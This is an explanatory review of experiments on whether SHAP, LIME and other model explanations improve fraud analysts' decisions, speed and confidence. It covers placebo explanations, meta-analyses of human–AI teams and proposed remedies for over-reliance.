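Analysts were 6 to 9 points more accurate with explanations than with the score alone. Jesus and colleagues report that this gain was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later called it significant. The gain of nearly 9 points with SHAP has a margin of error of about 9 points. Jesus and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. Analysts were less accurate with every explainer than with the data alone.

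The explainers differed more clearly in speed. Analysts were faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME or SHAP, but none of the three differed significantly from the score-only condition.

The last column of the table is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among the analysts. It is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The analysts had few payments in common, so there is little data behind the apparent loss of agreement when the score was added and its apparent return with LIME. The reported rates of agreement are consistent with just 10 shared payments in each of the first two stages and 13 for each explainer. If those counts are right, the fall in kappa from 0.41 to −0.02 came from four pairs of verdicts out of 30.

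The list of features an analyst saw also depended heavily on which explainer the merchant had installed. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its lists. SHAP used 89 features. TreeInterpreter used 107, and its most common feature appeared in 45% of its lists. For the same payment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features on average, LIME and SHAP shared 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 24%.

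The analysts rated LIME below the other two when asked whether the explanation had helped them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues suggest that LIME was the least popular because its lists were repetitive.

### A second experiment closer to the job

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment but kept the real fraud rate of about 15%, let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague as they can at work, and used 500 payments in each condition. They also added two conditions with placebo explanations, which look real but contain nothing useful, to test whether analysts respond to the reasons themselves or just to having a list on the screen.

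One placebo listed random features from the model's full set. The other listed six irrelevant facts, each coloured red or green at random. These included the seconds in the payment's timestamp, the number of cents in the amount and the last two digits of the IP address. Analysts could confirm that the facts were accurate, but the researchers had checked that none was correlated with fraud.

The main outcome was percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

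Regret = [0.8 × honest payments blocked + 3 × frauds approved] ÷ [4 × all honest payments]

Each term is a dollar value, and 0.8 and 3 are the costs given earlier. The 4 is the payment plus the customer's future business.

Suppose an analyst reviews 85 honest and 15 fraudulent payments of $100 each. If the analyst blocks 10 honest payments and misses 7 frauds, their accuracy is 83%. The blocked honest payments cost $800 and the missed frauds cost $2,100. Dividing the total of $2,900 by $34,000 gives a regret of about 8.5%.

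Another analyst could be just as accurate and cost the merchant much more or much less. An analyst who blocks 17 good payments and misses no frauds also has 83% accuracy, with a regret of 4%, while one who blocks 2 good payments and misses all 15 frauds has the same accuracy but a regret of 13.7%.

Amarasinghe and colleagues print the second cost as −3, but their formula adds it to the losses. Taken literally, that would count missed frauds as income and give the analyst in the example a regret of about −4%. The published results only make sense if the cost is 3, so the minus sign probably marks it as a loss.

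### Faster with the score, slower with reasons

The table gives the main results. The fourth column is calculated from the published figures, for reasons explained below.

| Condition | Regret | Seconds per payment | Seconds without escalation penalty | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 44 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
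| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 38 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 48 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 49 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 42 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 49 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 53 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

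This time the score raised accuracy by nearly 6 points, because the analysts blocked fewer honest customers while catching about the same share of frauds. Regret barely changed, since a blocked customer costs the merchant much less than a missed fraud. The mismatch between accuracy and regret was greater with LIME, which had the highest of both.

None of the three real explanations improved on the score alone. Regret was slightly higher with each of them, but not significantly. The researchers also recalculated regret using other costs, including missed frauds costing one to six times the payment's value, and found no significant difference between any of the conditions.

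In the final version of their study, published in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues found that analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with TreeSHAP explanations and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. The slowdown remained in a regression that controlled for differences between the three analysts and for the value of each payment. LIME added about 6 seconds, which was not statistically significant.

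These times include a penalty of 600 seconds for each escalated payment to cover the senior analyst's work. In the data-only condition, the analysts escalated 5.9% of payments, which adds about 35 seconds to the average. With the score, they escalated 2.2%, which adds about 13. So about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations. The analysts' own time per payment fell only from about 44 seconds to 38.

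The merchant saves money when senior analysts have less to do. But the calculation also assumes that senior analysts are always right, so fewer escalations are a pure gain only if the analysts were right to settle those cases themselves.

Most of the slowdown from explanations remains after removing the penalty. Analysts spent roughly 10 seconds longer on a payment with TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, and 4 seconds longer with LIME. The researchers tested only the combined times, so these smaller differences may not all be statistically significant.

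### What the placebo lists add

Regret was 9.0% when analysts saw random features and 9.7% when they saw irrelevant facts, about the same as with TreeSHAP. Other measures of correctness were also similar. This suggests that the content of the real explanations didn't help, since analysts should otherwise have done worse with the random or irrelevant lists. A comparison of only TreeSHAP and LIME would not have shown that random features did no worse than either.

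The ranking of the lists in the table is unreliable because a few large payments can decide it. If every payment had the same value and 15% were fraudulent in each condition, the error rates in the table would give a regret of 9.7% for LIME and 11.2% for irrelevant facts, which reverses their order.

The analysts could tell that the placebo lists were poor. They rated the quality of their information much lower when given these lists, even though they had the same payment data and score as before. However, they did not escalate more payments in response.

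Amarasinghe and colleagues noticed that the analysts were 11 seconds slower with TreeSHAP than with random features, and suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful lists by the end of the experiment. The escalation penalty is a simpler explanation, because the difference in escalations is enough to account for the whole gap. Without the penalty, the analysts spent about as long on a payment with random features as with TreeSHAP, and longest with irrelevant facts. This looks more like they were trying to make sense of strange lists than ignoring them.

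### What the analysts said, and the order of the stages

In interviews afterwards, the analysts described three ways of using the explanations. One found them helpful for deciding which data to look at, but paid closer attention only if they kept making sense. Another stopped using explanations that did not make sense and found this faster. The third read them carefully and double-checked them, and expected to speed up after learning to trust them. The analysts therefore spent at least some of the extra time checking the explanations, which they might not have done with a real queue.

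Most of their suggestions were about what the screen should show. They wanted reasons they could quickly verify against other data, an indication of whether a reason fitted the team's past decisions, and a record of how accurate such explanations had been. One asked for all the important information in one window, to avoid scrolling. Adding a list of six features to a long page gives analysts more to read, and those features could instead have been used to decide what the page showed first.

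The analysts said they approached the payments as they would for a client, though one found the experiment less stressful than live work because there were fewer payments to review. They also said that managers change priorities at work. For example, speed may matter more on Black Friday. No single measure of performance would capture these changes.

Both experiments ran their stages in the same order: data, then score, then explanations. With only three analysts, the researchers could not give each condition to a different group, so they randomly assigned payments to conditions. This made the payments comparable, but the analysts had more practice by each later stage. Practice may explain some of the time saved when the score was introduced. It can't easily explain why the analysts slowed down when the explanations were introduced, since practice should have made them faster. They may have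 needed time to get used to the lists, though, and a longer experiment would have shown whether the slowdown faded.

The order also can't explain why the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. The different fraud rates alone can't explain it either. If we apply the error rates from the first experiment to payments of which 15% are fraudulent, accuracy would still be lower with the score (72%) than with data only (77%). The analysts may have behaved differently because fraud was unusually common, or because they had no way to escalate. The lower accuracy in the first experiment may also have been due to chance, since there were only 200 payments in each of those conditions and the difference had a p-value of 0.08.

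### Why a true explanation might not help

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals analysts already use. An analyst who has noticed that the shipping address is far from the billing address gains nothing from an explanation that lists it. Recall was about 49% both with and without the score, which fits this idea but is weak evidence for it, because the analysts saw different payments in the two conditions and nobody knows whether they would have caught the same frauds.

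A more general argument comes from Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They imagine an ideal reader who knows how often each combination of facts goes with fraud, and always takes the action with the best expected result. A SHAP list is calculated from the payment's features and the model's output, so it contains no further evidence about whether the payment is fraudulent. They prove that the ideal reader can therefore do no better with the explanation than without it:

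R(features, score, explanation) = R(features, score)

R is the best average result anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. The score is calculated from the features, so a reader who can see all of them gains nothing from the score either.

Real analysts have limited time and have not memorised the fraud rate for every combination of 111 features. An explanation can still help them by pointing out something they missed, or something whose importance they didn't know. The proof rules out any other benefit, provided the reader can see everything the model used.

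Guo and colleagues turn this into three measures, which we can illustrate with the same 100 payments of $100. Approving them all loses $4,500. Suppose the features split the payments into a suspicious group of 20, with 10 frauds, and a group of 80, with 5. An ideal reader would block the first group and approve the second, losing $800 on honest customers and $1,500 on missed frauds. The analyst from the earlier example blocks 10 good payments and misses 7 frauds. With an explanation, the analyst catches one more fraud.

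| Who decides | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads the payments, and the merchant approves them all | $4,500 |
| The analyst with the data and score | $2,900 |
| The same analyst with an explanation | $2,600 |
| An ideal reader of the features | $2,300 |

The theoretic value of an explanation is the gap between the first and last rows, $2,200. This is the most any explanation could add by helping someone use the features better. The human-complementary value is the part of that gap that the analyst's own decisions don't capture, here $600. The behavioural value is the actual improvement, $300. Researchers can measure the behavioural value in an experiment, but they need the other two to tell whether a disappointing result came from a bad explanation or from a task with little room for improvement.

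Nobody has published the first two figures for the merchant, but the simulated study by Martin and colleagues gives a hint. Its machine-learning stand-in for the analyst had a regret of 9.7% without any explanation, while the real analysts had a regret of 8.9% with the score, so the stand-in extracted no more information from the data than they did. A better stand-in might extract more. But the review band consists of payments that are hard for the model to classify, and for these the features are least likely to show whether a payment is fraudulent.

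Guo and colleagues also applied their measures to two earlier experiments, and the results differed as the theory predicts. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own, they captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, which left much room for explanations to help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations added little information to their own judgments. The effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points.

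The hotel experiment also included a placebo that highlighted random words. It raised accuracy by 7 points, and its margin of error overlapped with that for highlighting the words the model used. Much of the clear improvement may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. Highlighting may simply make people read more carefully, which would help fraud analysts less because they already read payments carefully.

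### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The second experiment was too small to rule out an effect of explanations on losses. With 15% fraud, each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and missed frauds account for most of the regret. If every payment had the same value, the difference in regret between two conditions would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and because payments vary in value, the margin is probably wider. An explanation that cut regret from 8.9% to 7% would save the merchant about a fifth of its losses, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

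The study could also have missed some harm from explanations. The analysts caught about 39% of frauds with real explanations and 49% with the score alone. That drop would be serious if it were real, but chance could produce a gap that large. The researchers did not run an equivalence test like the one Weerts and colleagues used with students.

Three analysts are also too few to show whether explanations help some people more than others. They were the partner organisation's entire in-house team of fraud specialists, so the study describes that workplace well. New recruits who don't yet know which details matter might gain more from a list of reasons, but none took part in the experiment.

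Even so, the result counts against installing SHAP. The explanations took extra time, which the experiment was large enough to detect, and produced no visible benefit.

### Evidence from other teams of people and AI

Other experiments on alerts give little reason to expect a different answer. In the income experiment by Weerts and colleagues, students were about as accurate with SHAP charts as without them. None of the eight SHAP variants in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reliably improved analysts' accuracy or shortened their slowest reviews. The main exception is Rajhans's small security experiment, in which people did better with layered explanations than with a confidence bar.

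*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) describes the findings outside fraud and security as inconsistent. Part of the inconsistency may come from experiments without a score-only condition, like the one with the anaesthesiologists. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people made better decisions with an AI prediction than without one, but adding an explanation made no significant difference.

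The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on making decisions rather than creating content. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

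Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

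Neither merchant experiment included the model deciding alone, so we can't tell which of these cases fraud review resembles. The merchant could easily find out by choosing a cut-off within the review band, rejecting every payment above it, and calculating the regret on past cases. If the regret were below 8.9%, better explanations would be the wrong thing to work on.

The same team's newer analysis seems to favour explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

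The results from Vaccaro and colleagues are weak evidence about SHAP lists. They included only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excluded simple predictive models. They also compared experiments with explanations to separate experiments without them, which may have differed in other ways, and they call this part of the analysis exploratory. They measured the gain over people working without AI, so it doesn't isolate what an explanation adds to the AI's answer.

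The results may be poor because people in most experiments never learn whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than whichever of them did better alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero and only 24 results were available. No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

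The merchant's analysts received no feedback during the second experiment. They told the researchers that this was an important difference from their normal work, where they hear about their overall performance and specific mistakes. With feedback, an analyst might learn that "new device" is often a false lead when the customer has a long history. But the feedback fraud analysts get is lopsided, because missed frauds come to light more often than wrongly blocked customers. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. To test their idea fairly, the merchant would have to use past payments with known outcomes and tell the analysts about both the honest customers they turned away and the frauds they let through.

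## Can explanations raise confidence without improving decisions?

Some explanations raise confidence without improving decisions. The best evidence comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, published in April 2026, in which 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews. Three of the eight kinds of SHAP list clearly made people more confident, but none reliably made them more accurate. Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results.

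### Eight SHAP lists on one screen

The researchers wanted to compare definitions of SHAP, so they kept the display fixed. It had the model's score, four bars and the short generated sentences described earlier. Only the background distribution behind the bars changed, and some cases had no explanation, as a control. The cases came from five datasets: one on card fraud, two on credit, one on income and one on maternal health. Participants decided whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. If there was an explanation, they also rated it as clear or confusing.

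Some people are better at such tasks and some cases are harder, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the explanation from these differences. The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 40% chance has odds of 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 raises those odds to 1.05, or a 51% chance. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

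Confidence has three levels, so the odds ratio applies both to the odds of feeling at least moderately confident and to the odds of feeling strongly confident. Suppose that someone without an explanation feels weakly confident in 20% of cases, moderately confident in 40% and strongly confident in 40%. With an explanation, a ratio of 1.58 would change these to 14%, 35% and 51%. Strong confidence would become about a quarter more common, because the 58% increase is in the odds rather than in the share of cases.

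The table shows the results, with clear effects in bold. The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each variant to showing no explanation, and the clarity ratios compare it to the average explanation.

| SHAP variant | Source of values for absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | **0.57** |
| Mean baseline | Averages | 1.05 | **1.49** | 1.17 |
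| Uniform | Random values within a set range | 0.84 | 1.02 | **0.79** |
| Marginal | Past cases drawn at random | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Past values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | **1.52** |
| Conditional | Past cases that resemble this one | 0.99 | **1.58** | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Versions of the case with a different result | 1.02 | **1.55** | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Past cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | **0.68** |

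The mean-baseline, conditional and counterfactual variants each raised the odds of higher confidence by about half. These three results are unlikely to be due to chance, even after accounting for the eight variants tested. The filtered conditional variant's odds ratio of 1.30 is borderline and would not be significant after the same adjustment. The other four variants had no clear effect, so the paper's claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong. All eight odds ratios are above 1, but they share a control, so unusually low confidence in the control cases would have raised all of them.

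None of the accuracy ratios differs clearly from 1, but they are imprecise. The 95% interval for the conditional variant runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, that range means being right between 73% and 85% of the time. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that some explanations raise confidence than that they leave accuracy unchanged.

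Clearer lists did not explain the increase in confidence. People found the joint-marginal variant clearest, but it had no definite effect on confidence, while the conditional variant raised confidence most but was not significantly clearer than average. The fast approximator described earlier was wrong most often on the two variants that raised confidence most, conditional and counterfactual SHAP.

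Confidence also depended little on whether the model was right. For the same increase in the model's error on a case, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, but the odds of higher confidence fell by only 20%. People responded much more to the model's certainty, which an investigator can judge from the score, unlike its error. Their confidence dropped sharply when the model was uncertain, although their accuracy hardly changed after the researchers controlled for the model's error.

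### Test scores did not predict clarity or confidence

The researchers also compared computed measures of an explanation's quality, such as the deletion test, with people's responses to it, case by case. None of the standard measures correlated with greater clarity or confidence. The zero baseline had the best deletion score of the eight variants, but people found it the most confusing. The filtered conditional variant had the best insertion score, but people found it confusing too.

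People were less confident when they saw more concentrated, or sparser, lists, although such lists should be easier to take in and designers usually expect them to raise confidence. The study measures concentration by dividing the sum of the shares' sizes by the square root of the sum of their squares, so a lower ratio means a more concentrated list. A list that gives 0.40 to one feature has a ratio of 1, while a list that gives 0.10 to each of four features has a ratio of 2. One possible reason for the lower confidence is that the screen always showed four bars. Four bars of similar length may look like four separate pieces of evidence, while one long bar and three stubs may look like a single clue.

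Deletion tests measure faithfulness, so a team should still use them to check whether a list describes the model, but they don't measure how well its analysts will understand the list. The paper's advice on choosing a variant is awkward because it recommends conditional SHAP for clarity and then warns against it for inflating confidence. Joint-marginal SHAP was the only variant that was significantly clearer without clearly raising confidence, but it can easily create the impossible cases described earlier.

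### Who took part, and what other experiments found

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. They spent about 12% less time on a typical case than the other participants, with no clear difference in accuracy or confidence. The published estimates don't show whether explanations raised the professionals' confidence as much as the other participants'. The experiment took place in a controlled setting, so it can't show how analysts would adapt over months of use. It also covered only tables of data, not text or images.

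Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and two of them also worked on the merchant experiments, so the studies are not fully independent. The result is more credible because Feedzai would presumably prefer to find that explanations help.

The paper describes its findings as a risk of automation bias, but higher confidence is not the same as accepting a machine's output without enough checking. To demonstrate the bias, the researchers would have to show that people followed wrong scores more often when they had an explanation. They have released the individual reviews, so others could check for this.

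In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern with visual puzzles. Their 27 participants answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most.

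| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. The rise in confidence was small (0.2 points), and some of it may come from looking at the same puzzle for a third time, because the explanation always came last.

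Other experiments found no such rise. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in decisions made with AI advice. Their average rating was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, also found no significant change in confidence or in how often people agreed with the AI.

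The effect on confidence may depend on the type of explanation. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of predictions about business processes, confidence rose after people saw feature importances or rules, but not after they saw counterfactual explanations. This doesn't contradict the result for counterfactual SHAP, which looks like any other SHAP chart. A true counterfactual explanation tells people what would change the prediction, which may remind them that it could have been different.

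### How explanations persuade people

A reason can persuade people even when it adds no information. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, an experimenter asked people at a library photocopier if they could go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the experimenter gave no reason, 94% if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

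Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with an app that recommends meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group of ten saw no explanations. A second saw placebo explanations, for example that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw real explanations, which included how certain the app was. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. The two groups with explanations also reported similar levels of trust, mostly higher than the first group's.

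This result is only suggestive because each group had ten people, and choosing someone's lunch carries little risk. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, point out that empty reasons worked less well in Langer's experiment when the request was larger. The merchant's fraud analysts were not fooled by the placebo lists either, and rated them much lower than the real ones.

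Leaving out awkward facts can have a much larger effect. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and most objected to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. They wrote three summaries of the model, each a set of if-then rules that gave the same answer as the model in at least 97% of cases. They showed each student either the model or one of the summaries, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. About ten students saw each version.

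| | Race and gender shown | Race and gender left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jail terms and missed court dates left out | 9% would trust it (the model itself) | 70% |
| Jail terms and missed court dates shown | 10% | 88% |

Adding familiar features did not increase trust while race and gender were visible. Removing race and gender raised trust by at least 60 percentage points. Familiar features may have helped a little once those were removed, but the difference between 70% and 88% is only about two people.

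A summary can leave out race and still match the decisions of a model that uses it, because other features are correlated with race. If two features always have the same value and the model uses only the second, a rule that uses only the first can match every decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this agreement "fidelity". It is weaker than faithfulness because it doesn't measure which feature the model used.

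Unlike ordinary SHAP charts, their summaries were designed to mislead. With a marginal background, SHAP would normally attribute part of the prediction to race in a model like theirs, but the analyst might still never see this if race isn't among the few features on the screen.

Familiar reasons can also change how accurate people think a system is. In an image classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, whatever accuracy they had observed (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*). Analysts could likewise lose trust in a good fraud model because it relies on screen widths.

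Fluent wording adds to the effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, so people's accuracy didn't improve.

Even data scientists can trust explanation charts too readily. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model of people's incomes and either SHAP or a readable additive model with its own charts. They had planted six common problems. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the charts at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything wrong. Another saw the spike, couldn't account for it, and decided that it made sense because "the explanation clearly shows it".

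On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted SHAP because it is popular. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered people's confidence in the model but not their willingness to deploy it. Across all groups, only 18% rated the model's readiness as low. A 2024 paper by Kaur and colleagues cites several more studies in which practitioners and ordinary users misused or over-trusted such tools.

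### Does confidence matter if the decisions stay the same?

A bank could reasonably reply that how analysts feel about their decisions doesn't matter as long as the decisions are good. The April 2026 experiment partly supports this, since it showed no clear loss of accuracy. The merchant's analysts also escalated slightly more payments with real explanations than with the score alone, so there was no sign that explanations had made them too confident to ask for help.

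The reply fails if anyone uses the analyst's confidence to decide what happens next. Suppose a bank reviews a decision a second time unless the analyst feels strongly confident in it. Out of 100 decisions, 20 are wrong. The explanation changes none of them, but it raises the number made with strong confidence from 40 to 51, as in the earlier example.

| Analyst's confidence | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
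|---|---|---|
| Strong (no second review) | 40 decisions, 4 wrong | 51 decisions, 7 wrong |
| Weak or moderate (second review) | 60 decisions, 16 wrong | 49 decisions, 13 wrong |

The table assumes the 11 decisions that moved up were wrong as often as the rest of their old group. Three more mistakes now go without a second review, although the analyst's accuracy is still 80%.

Confidence may also make people less likely to change their minds. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence in a person's own first answer cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Nobody seems to have tested whether confidence gained from a SHAP list has the same effect, but if it does, an analyst might give too little weight to a customer's phone call an hour later.

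Explanations can also lead people to check an AI's suggestions less, even if their decisions haven't yet changed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's suggestions for a hospital rota. Explanations changed neither their confidence nor how many suggestions they accepted, but people looked more at the explanation and less at the rota, which suggests that reading the explanation had partly replaced checking. This would do no harm while the suggestions were good, but people would be less likely to notice a bad one.

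A bank also can't assume that analysts' behaviour is unchanged just because their ratings haven't changed. Papenmeier and colleagues asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then showed them the same tweets with a classifier's labels. Some people saw only the labels. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the four that most affected the classifier's label or four chosen at random. The study had 286 valid participants across nine groups, and the table shows the three groups whose classifier was 97% accurate.

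| | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1–5) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one | 6% | 36% | 17% |

People who saw faithful explanations reported less trust than people who saw none, but were six times as likely to follow the classifier when it was wrong. The percentages are rough because the classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to make this error. With a classifier that was 76% accurate, the rates were almost identical, at 11% to 13%. Analysts in the merchant's review band are closer to the second case, since most of the payments they see are legitimate and they know that the model is often wrong to flag them. The danger may be greater in a queue where nearly every highly ranked alert turns out to be real.

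### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-known remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the AI's answer or its reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI significantly more than showing explanations alone did. It mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it.

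Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing measures tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing can make automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, a discouraging comparison for a team that reviews alerts all day.

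Having analysts decide before they see the AI's output may also protect their decisions without limiting their confidence. Participants in the puzzle experiment committed to an answer first, and the explanation still made them more confident. A fraud team might do best to require a first verdict on only a sample of alerts, which would limit the extra work and give the bank a record of its analysts' unaided judgments.

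Another approach is to make reasons quicker to check, as the merchant's analysts requested. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. "New device" meets that condition if a click brings up the customer's login history, but not if the analyst has to search three other systems, because reading the whole payment might be quicker.

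In small studies, showing people evidence against the model has had large effects. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore their bail model by asking for different explanations, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it, compared with 88% of those who saw the most misleading summary. In the experiment on intuition by Chen, Liao and colleagues, seeing similar past cases with their true outcomes also helped people keep a correct answer when the model was wrong. Both kinds of evidence gave people facts that the usual explanation left out. A SHAP chart with bars in both directions gives people much less information for judging the model, because every bar comes from that same model.

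Stating the AI's uncertainty has done little so far to improve decisions. In Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment, the AI was wrong on four of every ten questions. People who saw its probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% for people who read a language model's explanation. The differences among the types of support were not statistically significant, and overall accuracy was similar for all of them. On questions from a law-school admission test, people who saw probabilities were 47% accurate, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. A language model's explanations raised accuracy on those questions to 72.5%, so explanations can sometimes improve decisions considerably.

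The probabilities did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the puzzle experiment would have been 69.5% if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy was 60.5% for people shown the same probabilities. The researchers worked out the rule after the experiment, so the 69.5% figure may be too high. The result still suggests that a bank may gain more by using uncertainty to decide which alerts need a person than by showing it to investigators.

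Explaining the AI's uncertainty in words did not help people match their confidence to the accuracy of its advice either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people without an explanation were 0.16 points more confident when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong. Among people given an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, the difference was 0.04 points.

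### Remedies that are still proposals

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) suggest that security teams correct the model's probabilities so that alerts scored at 30% are real attacks 30% of the time. They also suggest marking uncertain alerts and recommending escalation whenever it costs less on average than closing the alert. The escalation threshold is calculated the same way as the 21% threshold for the merchant's payments. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

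Chowdhury and Tanvir report that their display greatly reduced losses on a standard set of network traffic, but no analyst used it. Instead, a fixed rule made the decisions in each condition. The rule escalated alerts at a probability of 9% with the proposed display and 70% with a misleading one. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks, and missed attacks account for most of the losses, so most of the improvement comes from the thresholds the researchers chose. Their extra safety rule, which escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, has no effect because the 9% threshold already catches those alerts. The paper includes a plan to test whether analysts change their decisions when the display changes.

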